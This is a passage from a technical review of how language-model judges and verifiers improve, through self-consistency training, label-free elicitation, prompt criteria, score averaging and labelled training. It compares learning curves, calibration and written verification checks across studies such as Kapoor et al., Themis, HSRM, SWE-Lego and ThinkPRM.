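| Arithmetic | 62.9, 82.6, 96.5 | 74.3, 86.9, 82.9 |
| Changing one number in an equation | 71.2, 82.4, 97.0 | 97.0, 96.5, 96.3 |
| Keeping to a persona | 49.0, 87.0, 98.0 | 81.7, 91.6, 99.6 |
| Trivia | 79.9, 92.8, 96.4 | 65.4, 69.1, 69.6 |
| Rewriting in a style | 75.9, 90.6, 93.9 | 75.4, 82.7, 85.3 |
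| Harmful questions | 51.6, 79.7, 82.8 | 85.7, 96.2, 96.7 |
| Average | 65.1, 85.9, 94.1 | 79.9, 87.2, 88.4 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, which added 21 of the 29 points of agreement and 7 of the 8.5 points of judging accuracy. (The abstract gives a smaller gain in judging accuracy, 6.3 points.) Training on all the pairs, unfiltered, left agreement at 63.4% and raised judging accuracy only to 81.1%. On harmful questions, though, unfiltered training raised accuracy from 85.7% to 91.4%, so about half of the accuracy gain on those questions did not depend on filtering for agreement.

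The differences between tasks are more informative than the average. Accuracy rose by 11 to 18 points on judging whether a text fits a persona or is harmful, which depends heavily on knowing what standard to apply, but by only 4 points on trivia, which depends on facts. After three rounds, the model's trivia verdicts matched its own answers 96.4% of the time but were right only 69.6% of the time, which is what we would expect if missing knowledge limits its accuracy.

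Agreement also improved on material outside the training set, including trivia from a different collection, new writing styles and new categories of harmful question. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 15% across these three settings. They measured only agreement there, so the verdicts may not have become more accurate. A smaller model, Alpaca-7B, benefited less reliably. Its judging accuracy on harmful questions was 85.1% with the filter and 89.9% without it, perhaps because its answers and verdicts were too poor for agreement between them to be a useful sign of correctness.

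### Agreement without truth

On arithmetic, agreement rose by 14 points between the first and third rounds, while judging accuracy fell by 4.

In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) pursued agreement more directly. They compared the probability a model gives to an answer when generating with the probability it gives to "yes" when judging, across a range of candidate answers. They trained the model to rank candidates in the same order in both roles. On a task about categories, such as whether a poodle is a mammal, the correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.76 to 0.94 in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The model's AUROC as a judge fell from 0.970 to 0.935, so it became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a synonym task, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.77 and AUROC barely changed, from 0.861 to 0.870.

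Part of the trouble is that the two scores shouldn't match. A model asked to name a noble gas will seldom produce "oganesson", but it should accept that answer. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for how common an answer is by using the score

$$s(y \mid x) = \log p_G(y \mid x) - \log p_{G'}(y \mid x)$$

where $p_G$ is the probability of producing answer *y* to question *x*, and $p_{G'}$ is the probability of producing it when the prompt asks for an incorrect answer. A common phrase is likelier under both prompts, so the subtraction removes much of its advantage. They trained models to bring this corrected score into line with their verdicts, using some labels, and improved the models' ranking of answers while preserving the quality of the verdicts. But they chose tasks on which the models already judged better than they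 generated, so this is a remedy for the opposite of an evaluation deficit.

### Labels that a model makes for itself

The most striking label-free result comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method searches for a set of true/false labels that make sense together, by maximising

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

Here $P(D)$ is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, and $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time, usually keeping a change only if it raises the score. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

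They tested pretrained Llama 3 models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Even with a highly optimised prompt, these models often judged no better than chance. After the label search, these models matched models trained on correct labels at judging school mathematics solutions and truthfulness, and they beat the chat versions by a large margin. The method supplied no correctness labels, so it is hard to see how it could have taught the models mathematics. This is better evidence for the format explanation than Li and colleagues' result, because the comparison with correct labels shows how much those labels would have added.

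The sets of correct labels in that comparison were small, in one task only as many as fit in a prompt, and a larger set might have improved the models more. On truthfulness, the method did moderately worse than training on correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter model, but not with a 70-billion-parameter one. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs of replies. The assistant they trained with that reward model scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, but worse on mathematics and coding.

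The method also can't discover a standard that the model has no reason to consider. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found a less contrived version of this problem. They took pairs of mathematics solutions, one right and one wrong, and added an irrelevant feature to one of each pair, such as extra punctuation or a character who agrees with it. The most conspicuous features lowered the accuracy of label-free methods. On political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. So a judge may still need a few correct labels to learn which distinction matters, even if it learns nothing from them about how to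 draw that distinction.

### Criteria and repeated scores

Changing the prompt or the number of scores does not change the model's weights. Lail and Markham (2026) tested several such changes on RewardBench 2 in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. In this benchmark, a judge scores four replies to the same request on a scale of 1 to 10 and must give the best reply the highest score. A tie for first place counts as an error. One technique adds a sentence to the prompt saying what matters for that kind of request, such as valid steps and an accurate answer in mathematics. Another averages eight scores for each reply.

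| Method | GPT-5.4 accuracy (%) | GPT-5.4 ties (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 accuracy (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 71.7 | 20.4 | 72.3 | – |
| One score with criterion | 74.7 | 17.4 | 74.1 | – |
| Eight scores averaged | 81.5 | 4.5 | 82.7 | 84.8 |
| Eight scores with criterion | 83.6 | 3.2 | 83.4 | 85.8 |

In Lail and Markham's headline result, Claude Haiku 4.5 using both techniques scored 85.8%, 13.5 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 using neither. Some of that gain may come from the change of model. Within a single model, the two techniques together added 11.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 11.1 for Sonnet 4.6. Most of the improvement came from averaging scores, and three scores were enough to get about 70% of the benefit of averaging.

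Lail and Markham describe these gains as noise control, not new judgment, and the ties support that interpretation. With one score per reply, GPT-5.4 had a tie in a fifth of the cases. If a coin toss had settled half of these correctly, its starting accuracy would have been about 82%, and the eight scores would have added only about 2 points. Much of the apparent deficit would then come from the response format, a whole number between 1 and 10. This fits with evidence that models use partly separate internal circuits to form a judgment and to express it in the requested format.

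The criterion had less consistent effects. It raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics from 61.2% to 73.2% with one score, but lowered Sonnet 4.6's from 89.0% to 75.3% with eight scores. There were only 183 mathematics questions, but a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Evidently, a sentence that gives one judge a standard it lacked can make another judge less accurate if it was already doing well without it.

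Labels can also correct a judge's scores without changing the judge. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a small set of human ratings to fit a formula that converts a model's scores into predicted human ratings. Even a version that ignored features such as reply length improved the predictions. That version used the labels only to convert between scales, and a judge fine-tuned on a similar number of labels might learn only that conversion.

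### How many examples a prompt needs

Worked examples in a prompt contain labels, but very few. Five yes/no verdicts carry at most five bits of information, so if a handful of examples removed a deficit, the judge was missing little knowledge.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets. In most cases results changed little after three to five examples, although two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen on a dataset of speech recordings. The test checks whether a model can replace one of three human annotators without noticeably lowering the agreement among them, so it measures conformity to human opinion, not correctness.

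Performance plateaued early, but the examples didn't help much overall. Across 201 combinations of judge and dataset, judges passed the test in 37.3% of cases with no examples and 35.3% with five. Some individual effects were large, in both directions. With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate across datasets rose from 65% to 80%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 41% to 29%. On a text dataset called Loneliness, examples brought all eleven judges closer to the human annotators, but none passed. Agreement among the humans was 0.90, and replacing one of them with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.32 without examples and 0.59 with them.

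Examples seem to help least when the judge can reason first. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) tested how well models rank texts by difficulty. The first example per difficulty level raised the correlation with the true order by 0.080 when models scored directly, but by only 0.016 when they used built-in reasoning. Further examples did not improve the ranking on average, though they still helped models choose the exact level.

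Examples in a prompt change, among other things, how strictly a model judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports 96.6% accuracy with a basic prompt, 96.8% when a short piece of in-context material was added and 96.0% when a long one was added. With the long addition, the share of errors that were too lenient fell from 81% to 52%, but the total number of errors rose from 406 to 475. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.3% on ambiguous cases but fell from 98.1% to 93.6% on easier ones. The mix of verdicts in the examples also matters. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the number of "yes" verdicts among four examples from one to three, and found that extra "yes" and extra "no" examples did not have equal and opposite effects.

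These results fit Jiang and colleagues' earlier finding that doubling or tripling the number of worked examples did not help models choose among their own answers. Examples convey a standard well, but adding more does little to help a judge that can't tell two close candidates apart.

### What is left for training

If labelled training raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 71.7% with the ordinary prompt to 85%, it would close 47% of the gap to perfect accuracy. But the untrained model already reaches 83.6% with a criterion and eight scores, and measured from there, training would close only 9% of the gap. This second comparison is fair only if the trained judge also gets eight scores. A trained judge that reached 83.6% with one score would be cheaper to run, but the labels would not have given it any ability that the untrained model lacked.

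The errors that remain after these improvements are a better test of what training can add. With both techniques, GPT-5.4 still chose the right reply in only 48.8% of the cases that depended on exact instructions about format or content, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 68.1%. Lail and Markham turned off the models' built-in reasoning and did not measure how well the same models follow such instructions themselves. Some of these errors may therefore disappear when the judge can reason through each instruction in turn, and others may occur because the model also struggles to follow such instructions when it writes.

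## Learning curves from tens to thousands of labels

Learning curves are the most direct test of the format explanation, but researchers who plot them for judges count their training data in different units. Some count graded answers, while others count problems and grade dozens of solutions to each, so a training set of 25 problems may contain well over a thousand labels.

### A curve that rose late

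In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models to solve GSM8K problems. They had the models write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a verifier to predict the marks. On new problems, the fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it scored highest, a method known as *best-of-N*.

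With small training sets, adding a verifier brought no benefit over asking a fine-tuned solver for a single answer. With enough problems, it did much better. The full set had about 7,500 problems and 750,000 marked solutions. Trained on all of it, a 6-billion-parameter solver paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter solver alone.

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the slow start to memorisation. A verifier trained on 100 solutions to one problem can learn that the answer is 18 and ignore the reasoning, which doesn't help it judge solutions to other problems. When there are few problems, memorising their answers is easier than learning what correct reasoning looks like. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation, significantly improved verifiers that gave one score per solution.

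We would expect a flat start if the labels had to teach the model mathematics. The 6-billion-parameter model solved only about a fifth of the problems after fine-tuning, so it had little skill for the labels to bring out. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers began to help with fewer training problems, which also fits, since a larger model starts out knowing more. But the solver learned from the same problems as the verifier, so a small training set also gave the verifier worse solutions to choose from. Verifiers much smaller than the solver still helped a great deal, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that verifiers often relied on coarse heuristics, so the later rise may not have come from careful checking.

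### A thousand graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found a much faster rise. They used six open models, which were LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B, and a version of each tuned to follow instructions. Each model answered questions, and the judging task was to estimate the probability that an answer was right. The training questions came from 16 datasets on subjects such as science, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. The test questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and the researchers also used an open-ended version without the options. GPT-3.5 Turbo marked the open-ended answers against the reference answers. On five subjects, the accuracy figures based on its marks differed from those of human graders by 8.7 percentage points on average.

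Kapoor and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels. The first was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and leaves the model unchanged. The second added LoRA, so that training could also adjust the activations the classifier reads. The third used LoRA without the classifier. It added a question to the prompt about whether the answer was correct and trained the model to pick "yes" or "no". The probe beat untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but doing well on open questions required LoRA, and the version with the question in the prompt did best.

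Without training, the models judged their own answers badly. When Kapoor and colleagues prompted LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models for their confidence, even the best had a much lower AUROC on open-ended questions than the weakest trained model.

The learning curve covered 200 to 20,000 graded answers. About 1,000 were enough to beat the untrained methods and worked almost as well as 20,000. Larger sets helped further, with diminishing returns after about 5,000. A thousand yes/no labels on questions from other datasets can hardly have taught the models the facts behind 57 subjects, so this is good evidence that most of the improvement drew on something the models already had.

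The training used few labels but repeated them many times. Kapoor and colleagues ran 10,000 gradient steps with 32 examples in each, or 16 passes through 20,000 answers and 320 passes through 1,000. Most of the models date from 2023. Current models have probably been trained more on judging answers, so they may start much further along the curve.

### What the labels taught

A model can predict its own errors without judging any answer. If I know that a friend makes many mistakes in Finnish and few in Spanish, I can guess how likely she is to be wrong by recognising which language she is speaking, even if I understand neither. Similarly, a language model could learn that it usually gets organic chemistry wrong and give every answer on the subject a low score.

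To test for this, Kapoor and colleagues kept the mark that each original answer had earned but replaced the answer with a wrong one. Every answer in the training set was now wrong, so only the question could help the model predict the mark. The resulting judge did about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than a judge trained normally. So a normally trained judge learns from the labels both which questions are hard and how an answer relates to its question. Learning which topics are hard may take very few examples, so it could account for much of the early rise. A learning curve for the question-only judge would show whether it does.

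The probe may have relied mostly on subject matter. Kapoor and colleagues also trained classifiers on general-purpose text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of what a passage is about, and these classifiers did about as well as the probe. The judges gave lower confidence to answers to unanswerable questions than the untrained method did, but a judge can do this too by looking only at the question.

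The transfer tests favour the format explanation. The training data contained almost nothing from the social sciences, yet the judges did about as well there as in other subjects. A judge trained on open questions also worked well on multiple-choice ones. The reverse was harder, but LoRA with the question in the prompt still did better on open questions after multiple-choice training than a probe trained on open questions. If the labels had mainly supplied facts, the benefit should have stayed closer to the subjects they covered. (Other studies have found larger losses on unseen questions.)

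When Kapoor and colleagues trained models to judge each other's answers, Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did. This counts against the idea that training lets a model use a private sense of when it is wrong, because Mistral has no access to LLaMA's internal workings. Mistral 7B is generally the stronger model, so the knowledge explanation would predict its advantage once both judges have had the same practice.

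### Ranking solutions to the same problem

Comparing several solutions to the same problem rules out the question-only shortcut, because a judge that scores solutions from the problem alone gives them all the same score and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, measured AUROC this way, within each problem. Their judge is a small network of about 2 million parameters that scores a solution using a larger model's activations at the end of each reasoning step. The larger model, which stays unchanged, generates 64 solutions to each training problem. The researchers label these mainly by final answer, and the judge learns to rank the right ones above the wrong ones.

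With Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, increasing the training set from 25 to 500 GSM8K problems raised AUROC from 0.612 to 0.716 and the accuracy of best-of-8 selection from 83.4% to 86.2%. On MATH-500, going from 10 to 125 problems raised AUROC from 0.528 to 0.596 and accuracy from 75.5% to 77.8%, though results at the sizes in between were noisier. Each problem supplies many labels, so 25 problems come with 1,600 labelled solutions and 500 come with 32,000. Some of these labels were not useful, because solutions to a problem can't be ranked as better or worse if the model always solved it or always failed it.

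Li and Zhu also trained a network of similar size on the text of the solutions instead of the activations. Its AUROC was 0.519, barely above chance, against 0.714 for the network trained on activations. The labels alone evidently provided very little, and most of the ability to rank solutions came from what the larger model had already computed. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the text network also had to learn language from the same labels, but it does show that a few hundred problems provide little judging skill to a network trained from scratch.

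A probe can also stop improving early. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained one on a small reasoning model and tested it on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. With 56, 112, 224 and 448 training problems, the scores were 0.0833, 0.0821, 0.0809 and 0.0812. Eight times as many problems reduced the score by less than 3%. Their main experiments used 64 solutions per problem. At that rate, even 56 problems would give about 3,600 labels, so any steep improvement may have happened with fewer labels than the smallest training set contained.

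### Software attempts and written assessments

In a study of software repair, the curve was still rising with much larger training sets. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier, built on the open model Qwen3-8B, to score records of an AI agent trying to fix a problem in a codebase. A record can run to 100 rounds of opening files, editing code and running tests. The verifier predicts "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" is the score.

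The agent fixed 42.2% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt at each. When it made 16 attempts per issue and a verifier chose one, it fixed 47.6% with a verifier trained on 6,000 attempts and 49.6% with one trained on 18,000. The first 6,000 training attempts brought 5.4 of the 7.4 points gained. The last 2 points are only 10 issues and could be chance, although the verifier with more training data was ahead at every number of attempts per issue that Tao and colleagues tried.

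The choice of training examples can matter more than their number for models that judge written replies. In *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025), Hu, Xia and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model called Themis to imitate GPT-4's assessments of replies to many kinds of request, from translation to role-play. Each assessment contains a score from 1 to 5 and a list of strengths and shortcomings. Trained on all 14,010 assessments, Themis scored 0.4005 on a combined scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the best value on every measure. It scored 0.3959 when trained on just 800 assessments, about 6% of the data, with a well-chosen mix of tasks.

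Changing the balance between groups of tasks in the 800 assessments could halve the score, from about 0.4 to 0.2. Finding a good mix took many trials. If Hu and colleagues compared the mixes on their human-scored benchmarks, those human scores helped choose the 800 assessments and should count as additional supervision. Themis also learned from written assessments rather than bare labels, so this result is weaker evidence for the format explanation than Kapoor and colleagues' result with a thousand labels.

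Themis may have plateaued because the additional examples were worse, rather than because it had learned all it could. When Hu and colleagues added assessments at random, performance peaked at 800. When they first removed assessments that were unusually hard for a model to predict from the request, performance kept improving up to 3,200 and reached 0.4095, higher than with the full set. They blame the plateau on flaws in GPT-4's assessments. If they are right, better examples might have raised performance further.

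| Study | Task and measure | Model | Training data | Start | End | Did the curve flatten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | School mathematics, best of 100 | GPT-3, 6B and 175B | Up to 7,500 problems, 100 solutions each | No benefit | 6B pair beats 175B solver | No, it rose late |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Own answers on MMLU, calibration and AUROC | LLaMA-2 and Mistral | 200 to 20,000 answers | About 1,000 needed to beat untrained methods | Slightly better at 20,000 | Mostly, after about 5,000 |
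| Li and Zhu | GSM8K, AUROC | Qwen3-1.7B | 25 to 500 problems, 64 solutions each | 0.612 | 0.716 | No |
| Li and Zhu | MATH-500, AUROC | Qwen3-1.7B | 10 to 125 problems, 64 solutions each | 0.528 | 0.596 | Unclear, noisy |
| Kim and colleagues | AIME, Brier score (lower is better) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56 to 448 problems | 0.0833 | 0.0812 | Yes, at about 224 |
| Hu and colleagues | Quality of replies, combined scale | Qwen, 14B | 800 to 14,010 assessments | 0.3959 | 0.4005 | Yes, with a peak of 0.4095 at 3,200 |
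| Tao and colleagues | Software issues fixed, best of 16 | Qwen3-8B | 6,000 to 18,000 attempts | 47.6% | 49.6% | No, but it slowed |

Judges that check long work seem to need more data. Kapoor and colleagues' models judged short answers and had nearly levelled off by a few thousand labels, while Tao and colleagues' software verifier was still improving at 18,000. Length is only one difference between these studies, though. The verifier also had to choose among 16 attempts by the same agent, many of which probably failed in similar ways.

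### Calibration and discrimination

A judge that gives probabilities can improve its calibration, its discrimination, or both. It is well *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. It *discriminates* well if it gives right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones, which AUROC measures. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, a judge that gives every answer a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

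Calibration depends heavily on the training method. Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty that kept the trained model's predictions close to those of the original. Averaged over the six models, this reduced the expected calibration error, which is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 29.9% to 10.8%. AUROC, which measures how well the judge ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

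Calibration also carries over less reliably to new tasks. Kapoor and colleagues trained their judges on data that contained no programming, then tested them on 62 easy programming problems. For Mistral 7B, training raised AUROC from 66.2% to 85.1% and cut the calibration error from 70.2% to 21.4%. For LLaMA-2 7B, AUROC rose from 56.9% to 80.0%, but the calibration error also rose slightly, from 41.0% to 46.4%. LLaMA-2 7B solved only two of the 62 problems (3.2%), so a judge used to easier questions would naturally be overconfident. Its AUROC also depends entirely on where the judge ranked those two correct programs.

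Kapoor and colleagues set aside 2,000 graded answers to fit a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. This adjustment can't change the order of the answers, so it doesn't affect AUROC. But a calibration error reported for 1,000 labels may have required 3,000, counting the 2,000 used for the adjustment.

Judges that give scores from 1 to 5 have a similar problem. In an early version of Themis, about 56% of the scores in the training data were 4s, and the trained judge gave far too many 4s. When Hu and colleagues removed some of these examples, the average error fell from 1.068 to 0.908 points. Agreement with human scores, measured with full credit for an exact match and a quarter for a score one point off, rose only from 0.455 to 0.467.

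### How much of the gap training closed

Most of these curves have no ceiling that would make gap closure a meaningful measure. For example, the solve-and-compare baseline can't serve as a ceiling in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment. Their models always gave their most likely answer, so a model that solved a question again would produce the same answer and approve it. Because it would approve every answer, right or wrong, its AUROC would be 0.5, and any judge that ranks answers better than chance would beat it.

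For Themis, the natural ceiling is GPT-4, because Themis learned by imitating it. On a benchmark of real user requests, the untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had an agreement of 0.366 with human scores, Themis had 0.559 and GPT-4 had 0.595. The gap closure is therefore

$$C = \frac{0.559 - 0.366}{0.595 - 0.366} \approx 0.84$$

On a second benchmark, with synthetic requests like those in the training data, training raised the score from 0.437 to 0.582, closing 95% of the gap to GPT-4's 0.590. These figures measure how much of GPT-4's judging a smaller model can learn from 14,010 examples. They are weak evidence of how well Themis could judge with better teaching, since a student model can outperform its teacher.

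Perfect accuracy can reasonably be used as the ceiling for Li and Zhu's judge, because a final answer in mathematics is either right or wrong. The floor is an AUROC of 0.5, since a network that has learned nothing ranks solutions at chance. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics, training on 25 problems closed 22% of the gap between chance and a perfect ranking, and training on 500 closed 43%. On MATH-500, which contains competition problems, 10 problems closed 6% and 125 closed 19%. Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, since a solution can reach the right answer by luck and leave no sign of it in the activations.

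### Changes that helped more than extra labels

In several of these studies, changing what the judge could see or how it gave its verdict helped more than multiplying the number of labels. These changes give some indication of what the remaining errors have in common.

One such change was to let the model reason for longer. Li and Zhu trained judges on MATH-500 solutions that Qwen3 models wrote with and without a long deliberation first, reading activations only from the final solution. With Qwen3-4B, AUROC rose from 0.657 without deliberation to 0.884 with it, and gap closure rose from 31% to 77%. With Qwen3-1.7B, AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.736. The capacity explanation predicts such a gain. But deliberation also changed the solutions themselves and left fewer wrong ones, so the higher AUROC may depend on a small number of problems.

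Kim and colleagues let their verifier read the activations from many solutions to the same problem at once. On AIME, this reduced the Brier score from about 0.082 with one solution to 0.039 with 64. Given 16 solutions, the verifier picked a correct one for 46.2% of the problems. The model whose activations it read did so for 35.6% when prompted to compare 16 solutions in writing. Much of the benefit probably comes from agreement between attempts, since the verifier receives the share of matching answers as an input.

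The form of the verdict also mattered. Tao and colleagues trained a second verifier on the same attempts, but added a new component that outputs a number instead of "yes" or "no". It reached 46.8% with 16 attempts, against 49.6% for the original, so answering in words helped more than tripling the training data. This fits the format explanation, since the model already knows how to use "yes" and "no". Kapoor and colleagues also got their best results by asking the model in words. Some verifiers use words more extensively, writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

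A larger verifier helped only when it judged a stronger agent. Tao and colleagues found little difference between verifiers with 8 and 30 billion parameters on attempts by an 8-billion-parameter agent. On attempts by a 32-billion-parameter agent, the larger verifier raised the share of issues fixed from 56.6% to 58.8%. They suggest that a stronger agent makes subtler mistakes. The larger verifier was a specialised coding model, so it may also have known more about software.

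Even after training on thousands of examples, the judge model Themis sometimes lacked facts that a reference answer could supply. Hu and colleagues gave it a reference answer alongside each reply. On the benchmark of real requests, GPT-4 had drafted these references and people had corrected them. Agreement with human scores rose from 0.484 to 0.576 on factual questions and from 0.522 to 0.589 on mathematics, but only from 0.689 to 0.705 on role-play, where there is usually no fact to look up. On the synthetic benchmark, where nobody had corrected GPT-4's references, the overall gain was just 0.002.

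## Verifiers that reason in writing before the verdict

Most of the judges on those learning curves gave a score or a single word. A *generative verifier* gives its verdict as text, often after writing out a check of the solution. Training a model to do this gives it practice at judging and also far more computation for each verdict. Several studies report large gains from little data, but only the part of those gains that comes from practice supports the format explanation.

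### How a written check becomes a score

Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers were classifiers. They gave each solution a score without using the model's ability to write.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, kept that ability. Their simplest version works like Tao and colleagues' software verifier, with the probability of "Yes" as the score. In the fuller version, each training example also contains a written check *v*, which goes through the solution step by step before the verdict. When judging a solution *y* to a new problem *x*, the model writes its own check, and the score becomes

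$$r = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v)$$

The model samples its words at random, so a second check of the same solution may turn out differently. Averaging over *K* checks reduces the effect of a bad one:

$$r_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues usually set *K* to 32.

In one GSM8K problem, Tim pays $10 for Netflix and gets 20% off a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each. A candidate solution treated $10 as the price of the whole bundle, not of each service, and so got a discounted price of $8 instead of $16. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier worked out the bundle's price itself, marked the step as wrong and gave an average score of 0.0015. Its checks aren't always sound, though. It correctly rejected a solution about the time spent editing a song, but one of its checks also faulted a correct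 step.

### What the first generative verifiers learned from

Zhang and colleagues trained their verifiers extensively. Two of the tasks were word puzzles: joining the last letters of a list of words, and sorting words alphabetically. For these, they trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on about 50,000 and 100,000 attempts respectively. A program wrote the checks, so they contained no mistakes. For GSM8K, the training set had about 7,200 problems with up to 32 solutions each, or up to about 230,000 in total. Training ran for 300,000 gradient steps of 64 examples each, and the researchers kept the version that did best on held-out problems.

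Gemini 1.0 Pro, a larger Google model, wrote the GSM8K checks. The researchers gave it another solution that reached the right answer, which made errors easier to find, but left this reference out of the verifier's training data. They discarded checks that gave the wrong verdict, and they dropped a solution entirely unless more than half of its checks agreed with the automatic marking.

When these verifiers chose among several solutions, the share of problems solved rose from 5% to 45.3% on the word puzzles and from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K. The lower figures are for a single attempt without a verifier, so the gains include what any decent verifier would add. Results on harder mathematics suggest that this part is large. Gemini solved 37.9% of abstract algebra questions with one attempt, 50% when a classifier chose among its solutions and 53.5% when the generative verifier did, so the classifier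 alone accounted for 12.1 of the 15.6 points gained. Both verifiers had been trained only on school mathematics.

A model trained to say "Yes" or "No" without a written check did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so most of the generative verifier's advantage came from the written checks. On college mathematics, even one check beat the classifier. Repeating the checks helped further. On GSM8K, averaging two sampled checks was better than using the single most likely one. In a later study of competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), going from one verdict to eight per solution raised accuracy from about 43% to 48%, while a perfect verifier would have reached about 54%.

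Training also mattered when the amount of written reasoning was similar. Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to write 32 checks per solution, was a worse verifier than the smaller Gemma models trained on its checks. But Gemini had written those training checks with access to a correct solution, so the Gemma models learned from better checks than Gemini could write unaided. Written checks can also contain far more information than yes/no labels, and the Gemma models may have learned some mathematics from them.

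### A thousand verification chains

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed far less data because they started with models that had already learned to reason at length. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, writes a long check, or chain, that labels every step of a solution as correct or incorrect. The problems and solutions came from PRM800K, a collection of solutions to competition mathematics problems whose individual steps had been labelled by people.

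QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote the training chains. The researchers sampled four chains for each solution and kept only those that gave a readable label for every step, matched the human labels on all of them, and were no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 chains, with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. These chains cover about 8,000 step labels, just over 1% of the 712,000 in PRM800K's training set. The total supervision was somewhat larger, because the filter also used human labels to reject chains.

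Training a model with 14 billion parameters took only an hour and a half on one processor. It involved three passes through the data using LoRA, or about 190 gradient steps. The chains averaged 1,037 tokens, so the model had about a million tokens to imitate.

Khalifa and colleagues also trained classifiers from the same starting models on all 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM beat them by up to 8 points on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions. It also beat them by 8 points at choosing among answers to physics questions and by 4.5 points at choosing among computer programs. These comparisons show how much labelled data a written check can save, but they don't hold computation equal, because the classifiers produce their scores without writing anything.

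### Checking, or a stable output?

Comparing the trained models with the same models before training is more revealing. The table gives F1 scores on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench. F1 combines two kinds of error into a score from 0 to 100, and random guessing scores 39.1. An output is invalid if it contains no usable verdict.

| Starting model | F1, prompted only | Invalid outputs (%) | F1, trained | Invalid outputs (%) |
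|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 51.4 | 76.3 | 1.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 18.2 | 73.4 | 1.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 13.3 | 87.3 | 2.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 7.9 | 73.1 | 15.1 |

Some of the untrained models' outputs were invalid because the model tried to solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Other invalid outputs came from the model second-guessing itself until it ran out of tokens, or getting stuck repeating itself. Accurate checks by the 14B model were usually under 3,000 tokens long, while many inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000. The format explanation predicts these failures, since the models could evidently do mathematics but didn't reliably turn it into a verdict.

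Much of the 14B model's improvement may come from producing fewer invalid outputs. These fell by 11 percentage points while F1 rose by 14.5, although the two measures aren't on the same scale. When Khalifa and colleagues reworded the prompt to ask the untrained model for the first wrong step, its F1 rose from 72.8 to 77.7, a third of the gain from training, even though 17% of its outputs were still invalid.

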